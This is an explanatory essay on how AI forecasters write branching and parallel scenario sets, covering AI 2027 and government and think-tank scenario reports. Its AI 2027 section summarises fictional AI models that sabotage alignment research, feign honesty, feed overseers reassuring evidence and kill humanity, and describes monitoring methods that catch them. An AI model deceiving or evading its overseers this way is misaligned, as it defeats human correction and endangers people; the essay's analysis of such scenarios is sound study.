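# Branching endings and scenario sets in AI forecasting

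## What scenario writers do when they write more than one future

A scenario is a concrete, step-by-step account of how events could unfold from now to some later state. Military planners and oil companies have written scenarios for decades. More recently, researchers have written them about advanced artificial intelligence (AI). These scenarios describe which systems appear in which year, how rival companies and governments respond, and what the outcome is. Many of these writers publish more than one future. Some give a single story two endings, and others publish several stories together. A scenario set is a group of scenarios published together to show different possible futures, whether or not they share an opening.

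Writers who publish a set of scenarios show readers several ways the future could go. Readers may come away with that range of outcomes in mind, or with only one story. Which of these happens is an empirical question, and it matters in practice because many of these writers address policymakers.

### Scenarios, forecasts and recommendations

A forecast, in the strict sense, attaches a probability to a defined event. The Met Office's *Using ensemble forecasts in decision-making* gives the example of a 25 percent chance of more than 5 mm of rain at a given place within a given period. A single forecast of this kind can't turn out right or wrong. If a forecaster gives a 10 percent chance of rain and it rains, the forecast may still have been good. Testing it requires looking at all the occasions when the forecaster gave 10 percent and checking whether it rained on about one in ten of them.

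A scenario strings together dozens of events, most without a stated probability, and nobody can collect a hundred similar scenarios to check how often they come true. According to Tetlock and Scoblic (2021), in *Can We Reconcile Narrativist and Probabilistic Modes of Thinking?*, scenario planners hold that there are too many possible futures to discuss in terms of anything but plausibility, while forecasters believe they can calculate odds. Tetlock and Scoblic want to combine the two approaches, though several of their commentators doubted that this works under deep uncertainty. *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, by Anca Agachi, Miriam Pasternak Jørgensen and Molly Hickman, also proposes a combination. It argues that scenarios don't show policymakers which future is likelier, while forecasts do so only for very narrow questions.

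A recommendation about what somebody ought to do can also take the form of a story, which is one source of confusion. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) uses an older division of scenarios by the question behind them: what will happen, what can happen, or how to reach a chosen target. AI writers have produced all three kinds. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) gives predictive accuracy as its goal, and the AI Futures Project's *Footnotes* to that scenario add the hope that its events never happen. The group's later *AI 2040* is "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction", but it also includes predictions. The group recommends that the United States and China strike a certain deal, does not expect them to, and predicts what would follow if they did.

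### From Herman Kahn to AI 2027

Most accounts trace the practice to Herman Kahn, a strategist of nuclear war at the RAND Corporation. Kahn became known to the public with *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). According to INFORMS's *Herman Kahn at RAND*, he had left RAND to co-found the Hudson Institute by the time *Thinking About the Unthinkable* came out in 1962. The Hudson Institute's *The Use of Scenarios*, apparently from the mid-1960s, already describes much of what later writers do. Working through an extended scenario gives an analyst a feeling for "the branching points dependent upon critical choices", and the analyst can then explore the branches. It also makes it harder to assume that the year 2000 will look like the present, and forces the analyst to deal with details that people can avoid in abstract discussion.

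In response to the complaint that scenarios may have nothing to do with reality, the same text says that the scenario "is not used as a predictive device". It warns analysts against keeping to the most probable course of events, because history tends to produce sequences that most observers would have found implausible beforehand. *AI 2027*, by contrast, states that it aims for accuracy. Writers have used the word "scenario" for both purposes since the earlier text appeared, and readers of a set do not always know which one it serves.

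SRI, a research institute in California, was among the first to formalise the technique for business and government. Its *Scenario planning* lists Royal Dutch Shell among the companies that used SRI's approach. From the late 1960s, Shell developed the technique into scenario planning, the practice of testing decisions against several plausible futures.

*AI 2027* traces back to *What 2026 looks like*, a blog post that Daniel Kokotajlo published in August 2021, when he was at a research group named the Center on Long-Term Risk. He had written it for a workshop on "vignettes", or short future histories. He wrote a history of 2022, took it as given, wrote 2023 on top of it, and continued year by year to 2026. He argued that most stories start from the ending and arrange events to reach it, whereas real events run from past to future and aren't arranged to make a point. He acknowledged that he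 "had to make a bunch of stuff up" to get enough detail, and that in several places he kept a development that struck him as implausible because he could think of nothing better. He expected the real world to depart from his story quickly.

Kokotajlo's post got many details right. He and his later co-authors credit it with foreseeing training runs that cost $100 million, American export controls on AI chips, and the practice of letting a model reason at length before it answers. The blogger Scott Alexander, one of those co-authors, listed some misses in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*: the chip controls came in late 2022 rather than mid-2024, AI matched people at the board game Diplomacy three years earlier than the post predicted, and the expected rise in AI propaganda did not happen. The post's 2024 entry also mentions "Harris' election" in passing, but Harris lost. Kokotajlo and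 his co-authors are sympathetic judges, and they score the events one at a time. The history in the post did not happen as a whole, and Kokotajlo had told readers to expect that.

Scenario writers have several reasons for wanting more than one future. Kokotajlo wrote one path and asked other people for more because his group wanted a collection for its strategy discussions. *AI 2027* has a second ending, written after the first, because Kokotajlo and colleagues also wanted to show "a more hopeful way things could end" from roughly the same premises. A think tank may want several futures so that officials can check whether a policy would work in all of them. A writer may also feel that a single story conveys more certainty than they have. None of these reasons requires the second story to be as likely as the first, or the writer to have any view on how likely it is.

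### The forms a set can take

A branching scenario has a shared opening and two or more continuations, which separate at an event or decision called the branch point. *AI 2027* has this form. One of its endings is a takeover by AI, and the AI Futures Project's *Our first project* describes the other as "utopia (sort of)". The form suits a writer who wants to show how much depends on one decision, since everything before it stays fixed. For the same reason, it shows only one version of the opening. In *AI 2027*, AI systems take over all coding work in early 2027 whichever ending follows.

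Parallel stories differ from the start. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents five scenarios written for the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, which also put them online as *The future of AI*. In "Plateau", developers run out of good training data and AI agents keep losing track in long tasks. In "Big AI", agents become highly capable but still need human oversight, and a few companies come to control them. Each story has its own list of assumptions. Such a set covers a wider variety of futures than a branching scenario, but readers can no longer attribute the difference between two outcomes to one event.

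To make a grid, writers choose two uncertain factors and give each two possible values, which produces four combinations that can each have a story. The Centre for Future Generations describes its set this way, with AI progress either fast or gradual and development either concentrated in one dominant actor or spread over several. A grid covers the combinations of its two factors systematically, but the writers decide everything else in each story, and the four combinations need not be equally probable.

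Real sets often mix the forms. The Centre for Future Generations wrote five stories, too many to fit one per cell in a four-cell grid, and the grid's two factors were only a small part of how it built the set. The team began with nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI comes to automate AI research or whether a binding international agreement exists, which allow 512 combinations. It threw out those it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, and sorted the rest into about ten clusters. Where two of the resulting stories began alike, the writers used the same opening text until a distinctive event separated them. The published version gives each of the five stories two endings, so the set is a grid of parallel stories that each branch.

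### What a weather ensemble adds

People sometimes call a scenario set an "ensemble", a term from weather forecasting, where it has a stricter meaning. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs its model 51 times from slightly different starting conditions. The differences represent what the forecasters don't know about the current state of the atmosphere. ECMWF's *Ensemble weather forecasting* (2020) explains that a single run can mislead because it doesn't show how uncertain it is, while many runs produce a range of possible conditions.

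Forecasters can estimate a probability by counting the runs in a weather ensemble, but not by counting the scenarios in a set. If six of 24 runs bring more than 5 mm of rain, the Met Office puts the chance at one in four. Counting roughly works because forecasters design the runs as a sample of the possibilities. They still correct the results against past performance, and they do not take the count literally at the extremes. According to ECMWF's *Consideration of Probability*, an event that occurs in none of the runs may still deserve a probability of 1 or 2 percent.

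Scenario writers choose stories because they find them instructive, alarming, hopeful or useful to a minister. If three of five stories end in war, that proportion reflects the writers' choices and is not an estimate of the chance of war.

### Mode, median, and the parts of a story

A writer who wants to tell the most likely story has to decide what "most likely" means. The mode is the single most likely value, and the median is the value with half the probability on each side. Suppose a forecaster gives some breakthrough a 20 percent chance of arriving in 2027, 15 percent in 2028, 10 percent in 2029 and 10 percent in 2030, and spreads the remaining 45 percent thinly over later years. The mode is 2027, but the median is 2030, when the running total passes one half. A story in which the breakthrough arrives in 2027 depicts the most likely year, although the forecaster thinks there is an 80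 percent chance of a different one. Kokotajlo and colleagues state that 2027 was their modal year for human-level AI when they published *AI 2027*, and that their medians were somewhat later.

The 2021 post shows how easily the terms are confused. One copy is titled *What 2026 looks like (Daniel's median future)*, yet Kokotajlo describes it as a trajectory for which he knew of no similarly detailed alternative that was clearly more plausible, which sounds more like a mode. Dates have a median because they can be put in order, but whole histories have no such order. "Median future" can therefore at most mean a history in which things move at a middling pace.

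A conjunctive claim is true only if all its parts are true, while a disjunctive claim is true if at least one part is. In an example from ECMWF, the chance of rain is 40 percent in one period and 20 percent in the next. "Rain in both" is conjunctive, with a probability between 0 and 20 percent. "Rain in either" is disjunctive, with a probability between 40 and 60 percent. The exact probabilities depend on how rain in one period is related to rain in the other; if they are unrelated, the figures are 8 and 52 percent. A detailed scenario is a long conjunctive claim, so its exact course is always improbable. Its final outcome may be far more probable, because many other courses could lead to it.

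People's estimates do not always follow the rules of probability. Someone may put the chance of a serious AI accident at 10 percent, then give figures that add up to 20 percent when asked separately about the first such accident happening in a hospital, in a power grid or somewhere else. Psychologists call this tendency to judge the parts of an event as more probable in total than the event itself "subadditivity". It matters for scenario sets because they divide the future into named parts.

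### Four ways to misread a set

Critics of scenarios worry most that readers will anchor on one story, judging the future mainly by one member of a set, usually the first, the most vivid or the most discussed. Readers of a branching scenario can also anchor in a less obvious way, by weighing both endings carefully but treating the shared opening as settled.

A reader can also take the middle story for the most likely one even when it is improbable. This mistake is easy to make with three stories of slow, moderate and fast progress, because the moderate one looks like a compromise. The Royal Meteorological Society's *How to interpret an ensemble forecast* notes that the runs of a weather ensemble sometimes diverge into two separate groups. AI progress could behave similarly if it either stalls or speeds itself up, which would make the moderate story unlikely.

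Giving each story equal odds has no better basis, though it looks fairer. The Centre for Future Generations considered putting likelihoods on its scenarios and decided against it, so a reader who gives each of its ten endings 10 percent has made the figure up. Equal odds also make the probability of a bad outcome depend on how the writers happened to divide the material. With one good ending and one bad ending, it is 50 percent. If the writers split the bad ending into two versions, it rises to 67 percent.

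Finally, a reader may assume that one of the published scenarios has to come true. The Centre for Future Generations left out the possibility that powerful open-weight models (models that anyone can download and modify) circulate without large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers and the list had to stay short. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of *AI 2040* said that it lacked a future in which the American government simply takes over the AI companies. The Hudson Institute had conceded in the 1960s that scenarios "may do little or nothing for the possibilities they do not focus on".

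These errors need separate evidence. An experiment in which a second story weakens people's belief in the first is evidence about anchoring, but it doesn't show whether they now think the two stories cover every possible future. A survey that attaches a probability to each story can correct the assumption that the stories are equally likely, but it will strengthen the impression that the set is complete unless it also offers "none of these". Fixing one error can also cause another, since a writer who adds a third story to weaken the hold of the first may create a middle one that readers assume is the most likely.

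## AI 2027 and the scenarios that followed it

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that Kokotajlo directs, published *AI 2027* in April 2025. The story runs month by month from mid-2025 to October 2027. Readers then pick one of two continuations, "race" or "slowdown", under the heading "Choose Your Ending". The story follows two fictional companies, the American OpenBrain and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. Kokotajlo and colleagues invented OpenBrain to avoid singling out a real company, and imagined its competitors as three to nine months behind.

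### The shared opening

OpenBrain trains AI systems to do AI research, so that each one speeds up work on the next. In early 2026, the company makes algorithmic progress 50 percent faster with its model Agent-1 than it would without it. Agent-2 triples the pace in January 2027. By September, OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each better at AI research than any human, and the company makes about a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week.

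China's government starts pooling the country's AI research under DeepCent in mid-2026, and in early 2027 it steals Agent-2's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. DeepCent is still only two months behind that autumn, so anyone at OpenBrain who argues for caution has to explain why the company should give up its lead.

Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from the ones its developers tried to give it. In the story, this happens because OpenBrain mostly rewards the model for succeeding at difficult tasks and can check its honesty only in a narrow range of cases, so the model learns to succeed and to look honest. It plans to build a successor that serves its own aims. The older Agent-3, which monitors it, then finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 makes them better at some tasks in alignment research, which is meant to give AI systems the intended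 goals. Noise should make a model worse at work it is trying to do well, so the improvement suggests that Agent-4 had been sabotaging the work. Probes of its internal activity also pick up signs of thoughts about deception and takeover, but such probes raise false alarms.

Kokotajlo and colleagues are less confident about the scenario from 2027 onward. Up to the end of 2026, they mostly extended existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. In 2027, AI systems start to accelerate their own development, which makes events much harder to predict. Over that year, AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing humans at every task. This pace is roughly the authors' median guess, but they say it could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster.

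### The vote in October 2027

In October 2027 a whistleblower leaks an internal memo about Agent-4 to the *New York Times*. The White House, already nervous, sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials. The worried researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Other researchers and executives reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is close behind. The chief executive proposes a compromise of extra safety training and closer monitoring, which would let OpenBrain continue at almost full speed.

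The race and slowdown endings share the same story until the committee votes on whether to keep using Agent-4. It votes 6–4 to continue in the race ending and 6–4 to slow down and reassess in the slowdown ending, so two members changing sides would turn one result into the other.

The committee votes only because Agent-3 and the researchers noticed that something was wrong. In its notes to the scenario, the AI Futures Project calls it "very plausible" that nobody would have caught Agent-4, which by then is somewhat superhuman at the relevant work. In that case there would be no memo or vote, and events would presumably go much as they do in the race ending. The project is therefore not sure that decision-makers will get the chance to choose between the two endings.

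### What happens in the two endings

After the vote to continue, OpenBrain makes quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not the problem. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 around a single goal, to make the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 ensures the committee sees only reassuring evidence, and the President turns down a Chinese offer of major concessions in return for a pause. December 2027 is probably the last month when humans could have kept control. During 2028 the American and Chinese systems each persuade their own side to arm against the other, and by the end of the year new industrial zones are producing a million robots a month. In 2029 the two countries agree to replace both systems with Consensus-1, which the systems design together. Both governments believe it will look after their people, but it inherits the systems' misaligned goals. In mid-2030 it releases biological weapons that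 kill almost everyone, and drones hunt down the survivors.

After the vote to slow down, OpenBrain cuts off the memory that copies of Agent-4 share, so they have to write to one another in English. It brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, who isolate earlier versions of the model and question each one. The copies can't coordinate their lies, which contradict each other, and OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down. It then builds Safer-1, which reasons in English that people can read. Safer-1 speeds up research 20 times, compared with 70 times for Agent-4. It is still misaligned, but any serious plotting would show up in its written reasoning. Researchers read that reasoning and learn which training methods produce the goals they want. Safer-2, in January 2028, is the first model in the series to have those goals, and it helps to build stronger successors.

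The President uses emergency economic powers to protect OpenBrain's position, shutting down the AI projects of five trailing American companies and selling most of their computing power to OpenBrain. The company's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20 to 50 percent. Safer-4 arrives in April 2028. Human researchers can't keep up with it and rely on tests and safety arguments that AI systems mostly wrote. Safer-4 turns out to be aligned, but its Chinese counterpart, DeepCent-2, is misaligned and in July secretly offers to betray China in exchange for resources in space. The two systems bargain and arrange a treaty that both governments welcome. Around 2030 the Chinese government falls in a bloodless coup, countries join a world government under obvious American control, and people begin to settle the solar system.

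| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| Vote in October 2027 | 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 | 6–4 to slow down |
| Superintelligence (AI far better than the best humans at every cognitive task) | December 2027 | April 2028 |
| Goals of the American AI | Agent-4's | Those its developers intended |
| Goals of the Chinese AI | Misaligned | Misaligned |
| US–China treaty | 2029 | July 2028 |
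| Around 2030 | AI kills almost everyone | A prosperous world under American control |

The slowdown delays superintelligence by four months. Both endings include the robot build-up and a treaty that AI systems negotiate, and they describe the painless loss of jobs in nearly the same words. In the race ending, people in 2029 enjoy cures for most diseases and a luxurious basic income, and most of them think that developers have solved alignment. People living through the two endings would notice little difference between them until 2030. Although the outcomes are very different, both endings rely on the same view of how fast AI advances and how its training goes wrong.

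In the hopeful slowdown ending, the Oversight Committee, by 2028 a group of ten to twenty executives and officials, controls the most powerful AI in the world. In a box near the end, Kokotajlo and colleagues consider whether its members give up that control or use it to end democracy. They find both plausible and sketch how each could come about. The slowdown ending therefore contains a second branch, though they do not write it as a story.

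### How the authors wrote the endings

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the race ending first. They worked forward from the present, one period at a time, without aiming at any particular outcome, and then scrapped the result and did it again. Co-author Eli Lifland told Daniel Filan in an August 2026 podcast interview (AXRP, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*) that the first draft dated to early 2024.

The AI Futures Project decided in advance that humans would remain in control in the slowdown ending, then looked for the most likely way to get there from the same branch point, with Agent-4 already misaligned and OpenBrain already very powerful. The project notes that this was harder because it was trying to reach a good outcome from a difficult situation. The slowdown ending is therefore partly the kind of story that Kokotajlo had complained about in 2021. It describes how humans would stay in control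 if they did, while the race ending describes what would happen next without that condition. Both endings can be good answers to their respective questions even if humans are unlikely to stay in control.

Filan asked Lifland why a forecast should have two endings when its authors considered the race ending more likely. Lifland said he was trying to remember the biggest reasons, but he thought it was valuable to show what success would look like and which decisions separated it from failure. The authors had also worried that a single ending would make them look more confident than they were, and they wanted to appeal to a wider range of readers.

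A second ending can correct the impression that a scenario is overconfident about the outcome. It does much less to correct that impression about the date or speed of events, because superintelligence arrives by April 2028 in both endings.

Lifland also described an ending that the team tried for a while to write but couldn't, in which a slowdown still ends well even though two or three extra months are not enough to solve alignment. They had trouble writing anything that seemed realistic because a longer pause needed geopolitical assumptions that they found very hard to make. This is evidence about the team's beliefs, not about what governments would do, but it explains why the published slowdown is so short and needs so much luck.

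Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledge that the slowdown ending depends on luck. They write that it "makes optimistic technical alignment assumptions", and call it their best guess at how people could muddle through. They think the vote to slow down is better than the vote to race, but they don't endorse many of the decisions that follow in either ending. *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is harsher and treats the race ending as the only realistic one.

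AI 2027 treats its race ending as likelier than its slowdown ending but doesn't give odds for either. In a note on the endings, the authors explain that they based the race ending on what seemed most plausible to them. Lifland told AXRP that the authors would put different probabilities on things going well in the slowdown ending, but he gave no figures in that answer.

Even the race ending is not a sequence of the most likely events. Lifland pointed out that picking the most probable development for every month makes a story too quiet. In his example, a startling event with a 3 percent chance of happening in any given month is never the best guess for that month, so it is always left out. If the months are independent, however, the chance that it happens at least once in two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52 percent. Lifland thought that *AI 2027* probably had too few such surprises. *AI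 2027* also had to include specific details that its writers considered unlikely. From memory, Lifland put the probability of the specific goals that the story gives its AI at perhaps 10 or 20 percent.

According to Lifland, the timeline in AI 2027 was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when the group began writing, but that median had moved to a later date by the time of publication. Shifting the story to 2028 or 2029 would have required extensive rewriting, so the group made few changes. The year in the title later caused a dispute.

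### The tabletop exercises

The authors also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which a group simulates how the development of advanced AI might go. The AI Futures Project's *About Us* page gives a later count of more than 30 and describes four-hour sessions for 8 to 14 people. Participants have included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as congressional staff and journalists.

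Each exercise begins in the scenario's April 2027, when an American company has just built an AI that codes better than any human and China has stolen the model. The project chose this starting point because it is the last part of the story that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction". After April, major governments will consider extreme moves. The exercises treat everything after that point as open, but the published story doesn't branch until October, so its readers see six months of events as fixed, including Agent-4's misalignment, the discovery of that misalignment and the leak.

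The exercises produce a wider range of outcomes than the two endings cover. Most reach superintelligence. Governments sometimes stay passive and cede power to the leading company, and the AI sometimes follows human intentions and sometimes does not. Cyberattacks always occur, Taiwan is occasionally invaded, and a few sessions have escalated into a world war. The exercises are better at turning up possibilities that the writers had missed than at measuring how likely they are. The sessions differ from the runs of a weather ensemble because the players know that they are in a game about AI risk, the organisers set the starting conditions, and the project reports the results as "sometimes" and "in a few cases" without a tally.

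### Unwritten branches and the prize

Kokotajlo and colleagues explored many other branches while writing *AI 2027*. The committee can choose to race or slow down, and Agent-4 can be aligned or misaligned, which gives four possible scenarios. *AI 2027* covers the two in which Agent-4 is misaligned. It leaves out a race that goes well, an obvious candidate for another branch and the future that many people in the industry expect. The AI Futures Project says in its notes that most leading AI companies arguably aim for something like the race ending, except that they don't expect their systems to be misaligned.

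The AI Futures Project invited readers who disagreed with *AI 2027* to branch off wherever they thought the story first went wrong. It promised $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario, $100 to anyone who found an error, and at least $250 to anyone who changed the authors' minds enough that they would have written the scenario substantially differently. It gave *AI and Leviathan*, *A History of The Future* and *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years* as examples of the standard it had in mind. David Abecassis, who had contributed ideas early on, wrote an alternate branch, and the project's website links to it.

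A prize like this can bring in futures that the original authors would not think of or would not believe. But entries qualify on quality, whether or not they fill a particular gap. Ten excellent entries about AI takeover would qualify and still leave readers without a story in which the race ends well.

### Later stories

Several later stories change something that both endings of *AI 2027* hold fixed. *A 2032 Takeoff Story* delays the rapid advance of AI by five years. This is useful for readers who accept that AI could speed up its own development but doubt that it will do so in 2027. The delay also gives governments and rival companies five more years to act before the critical period begins.

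AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) gives OpenBrain, which dominates the American field in *AI 2027*, two strong rivals. Several real companies seemed to be competing for the lead by the start of 2026, so in the new story NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs are each only one month behind OpenBrain as 2027 begins. In the earlier scenario's slowdown, OpenBrain can spend October 2027 building a weaker model because the other American companies are well behind, and the government then takes them out of the race. With two rivals only a month behind, OpenBrain could lose its domestic lead during the same pause before the government acted.

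The AI Futures Project names a second key difference from *AI 2027*, which concerns OpenBrain's decision to shut down Agent-4 after learning that the model is misaligned. Because the competing-AI story makes two changes at once, a reader can't tell how much of any difference in its ending comes from the extra rivals and how much from the treatment of the misaligned model.

These stories came out separately, over more than a year. Readers of *AI 2027* in the spring of 2025 saw two endings, but no version with a different date or number of companies. The competing-AI story is also described in terms of its differences from *AI 2027*, so readers need to know *AI 2027* to follow the changes. *AI 2027* therefore has a more prominent place among these stories than its authors' odds alone would justify.

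When Kokotajlo and colleagues released *AI 2027*, they said that their policy recommendations would come later and would be "quite different from what is depicted here". *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, provides those recommendations. It recommends Plan A and contrasts it with four other courses of action, Plans B, C, D and S. Plan A comes first because its authors want it to happen, not because they expect it to.

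According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group proposes to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, forcing AI companies to be more transparent, and spreading power across more companies and countries. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* does nearly the opposite of spreading power, since it puts half of the world's AI computing power in one company and control of that company in one committee. The group's date for superintelligence is also about twelve years later than the slowdown ending's, which is only four months later than the race ending's.

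Plan A depends on a deal between the United States and China. In the slowdown ending, diplomats consider a pause, a joint research project and an international regulator in December 2027, but end up doing nothing. Kokotajlo and colleagues had already listed ways to verify such a deal. Inspectors could confirm that chips were switched off, or tamper-resistant devices could report what the chips were computing. Spies could look for secret training runs, and better lie detectors might eventually help. The group judged the main obstacle to be political, because neither government wants to be seen as giving in and neither trusts the technology to guarantee the other's honesty.

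## Sets of parallel AI scenarios from governments and institutes

Unlike *AI 2027* and its sequels, reports from governments and think tanks usually present several futures together and give none of them priority. These institutions first list the factors that could vary and then write the stories.

### How the Centre for Future Generations chose its stories

The Centre for Future Generations worked on its set of scenarios from August 2024 to April 2025. It began with 25 factors that could change a major decision about AI, and kept nine that were as independent of one another as possible. It dropped public backlash, for example, because it would matter mainly by slowing development or leading to a treaty. It dropped job losses because they depend largely on how autonomous AI becomes.

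The team defined each remaining factor precisely enough for a yes-or-no answer. AI research counts as automated if agents can make the whole research process at least three times faster. An international agreement counts if at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the European Union and China, bind themselves to restrict the development of powerful models.

To reduce the 512 possible combinations, the team looked for pairs and triplets of answers that did not belong together. It ruled out an arms race without automated AI research, reasoning that governments would probably not treat AI as a security priority unless it improved very rapidly. Ruling out one pair of answers to two yes-or-no questions removes a quarter of all combinations, here 128. The team also excluded futures in which alignment remains unsolved but AI does not automate research, because less capable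 systems would pose less danger from misalignment. Together, the two rules leave only 64 of the 256 combinations without automated research, and all 256 with it. Two judgements that other analysts could dispute therefore removed most of the slower futures.

When the team grouped the remaining combinations, it asked which groups policymakers most needed to see. If changing one factor made little difference to the decisions a scenario raised, the team merged that variation into another scenario. It also estimated how fast the computing power used for the largest training run would grow in each of the five finished scenarios, to make them easier to compare.

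| Scenario | Progress | Initial yearly growth in training compute | Endings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Gradual | 2.5 times | A Bright Winter; Decentralised Mayhem |
| Big AI | Gradual | 3 times | The Agent Economy; Silicon Blackmail |
| Diplomacy | Fast | 3.25 times | Licensed Utopia; Unstable Pause |
| Arms Race | Fast | 3.25 times | Hot War; Multipolar World |
| Take-off | Fast | 3.5 times | The Cognitive Revolution; Loss of Control |

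The team derived these growth rates from the stories, so they describe the stories and are not evidence for them.

Twenty experts from academia, civil society and government commented on the drafts. The team excluded people with direct ties to the AI industry. The team had assumed that an arms race would lead to acute conflict, but some reviewers thought that states might act more cautiously and settle into a long standoff, so the team wrote both versions. The second ending therefore reflects a disagreement among experts, unlike that of *AI 2027*, which began as an attempt to show how things could go well.

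The Centre for Future Generations lists four assumptions for its Plateau scenario: more computing power brings sharply diminishing returns, AI agents remain unreliable on complex tasks, businesses take years to adopt AI, and investors stop paying for ever-larger projects. In early 2027, a fictional company called FrontierAI gambles on a training run that uses five times the computing power of any public model.

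In A Bright Winter, the run achieves little and AI shares collapse. Cheap, useful tools keep spreading, and by 2029 people regard AI as just another tool. In Decentralised Mayhem, the run succeeds, and four months later another company, OmniAI, releases a comparable model that anyone can download. After a research collective removes the model's safeguards, hackers flood poorly protected systems with attacks, and governments ban the open publication of large models.

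Plateau branches on the result of an experiment, while *AI 2027* branches on a committee's vote. Officials can prepare for either experimental result but can't choose which one occurs. Decentralised Mayhem contradicts the scenario's first assumption, because extra scale, combined with a new training method, does bring a large improvement. An official who reads only the scenario's name and assumptions would not expect its most dangerous part.

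### The British government's five scenarios

The Government Office for Science produced the United Kingdom's first set, the *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, in 2023 and published it in April 2025. More than 70 experts contributed. The office chose five uncertainties and described two extreme outcomes for each, which gave 32 combinations. It eliminated the incoherent ones, and experts voted for the five most diverse and informative of the remaining 13. Selecting for diversity can exclude a likely scenario because it resembles another.

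The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) updates that set. The office kept the method and many of the themes but rewrote every story. It also separated job displacement from adoption, since AI can spread widely without replacing many workers. The office scored each story from 1 to 5 on each of the resulting six uncertainties.

| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
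|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

Each story has a radar chart, which plots its six scores on lines from a centre and joins them into a shape. Readers can compare the shapes quickly, but a larger shape does not mean a better future, because a high score is good for security and bad for displacement. The scores also measure where a story falls within the plausible range for 2030, so a 1 for capability does not mean that AI is weak. In Slow Burn, AI writes nearly all code by 2030. The scores are rough judgements, and Slow Burn's score for access is 3 in the scenario itself but 2 in an annex.

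The most useful comparison is between Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, because AI has almost the same abilities in both. In Augmented Growth, law, social attitudes and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most tasks. Firms mostly use AI to produce more, and unemployment stays stable. In Transformation Economy, firms automate many jobs that people can do remotely. Only half of the displaced workers find new jobs, and much of the profit goes abroad. Comparing the two shows ministers that they cannot predict employment from AI's abilities alone.

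The office chose not to estimate how likely each scenario is. It also left out any action by the British government, so that officials can add a policy to each scenario and consider how it would change the outcome. The worst scenarios therefore describe what might happen without British intervention.

The office lists themes that recur across most or all of the stories. AI becomes more capable in all of them, including the two in which progress slows. Adoption grows unevenly, office work changes even where unemployment stays low, and countries continue to compete. Since the office wrote all five stories, a feature they share may be something it assumed each time.

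One of the themes is that a few companies will continue to dominate frontier AI. This conflicts with Open Frontier, in which many companies and countries compete at the frontier. The office in effect treats Open Frontier as less likely than the alternatives, though it gives no number. The Centre for Future Generations similarly declines to give odds for its scenarios but calls non-disruptive futures "unlikely". Whether such sets should include probabilities is disputed, but both of these sets make judgements of likelihood without them.

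### The OECD's four speeds of progress

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published a simpler set of scenarios in February 2026. In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) vary only the pace of technical progress, which stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They describe what AI can do in each case but leave out most of the social and political consequences.

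The paper scores AI on nine abilities, such as language, creativity and physical manipulation, on a scale where 5 is roughly human level. AI systems of late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on each. If progress stalls, the scores in 2030 are unchanged. If it accelerates, AI reaches 5 on seven abilities and 4 on the two that involve robots and physical work. The paper also gives evidence for and against the plausibility of each scenario.

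The four main scenarios by Hobbs and colleagues assume that different abilities keep improving at roughly the same relative rates as before. Because this could easily be wrong, they add two variants to each scenario, "Forgetful AI" and "Digital-Only AI", in which progress continues but a particular weakness remains. The variants show differences that the single axis would hide, without requiring eight more full stories.

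Hobbs and colleagues assign no probabilities and warn that their scenarios and variants do not cover every plausible future. They report that the experts they consulted generally expected performance in line with the two middle scenarios, but regarded a wide range as plausible and had little confidence in their own predictions.

The OECD's slowest scenario, based on information up to October 2025, soon became outdated. As a rough guide, it assumed that stalled AI could complete software tasks that take a human expert four hours, with a success rate of about 50 percent. Measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, put the equivalent figure at 12 hours by February 2026, according to the Government Office for Science. Progress could still stall, but for software it would be at a higher level than the scenario describes.

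### Two desirable futures

The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes beneficial technology, chose two positive futures for its AI Pathways. The Future of Life Institute's *Envisioning positive futures with technology* dates the project to August 2025. In the "tool AI" pathway, people develop advanced but controllable systems that speed up progress without replacing humans. In the "d/acc" pathway, short for decentralised, democratic and defensive acceleration, many groups develop technology that helps societies protect themselves.

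The Foresight Institute interviewed experts and asked for several rounds of comments on its two AI pathways, which run to 2035. Contributors included Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, and the economist Anton Korinek, according to *Foresight Institute launches two possible future scenarios with AI*. Contributors did not necessarily endorse the pathways. The announcement *Two new AI futures mapped out* presents them as starting points for criticism, not as predictions.

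The institute selected both stories for being desirable, so they can't convey the range of possible outcomes. They address how people might reach a good future and what they would have to give up on the way. They are not strict alternatives, and *How we keep humans in control of AI (with Beatrice Erkers)*, a Future of Life Institute interview about the project, discusses ways to combine them.

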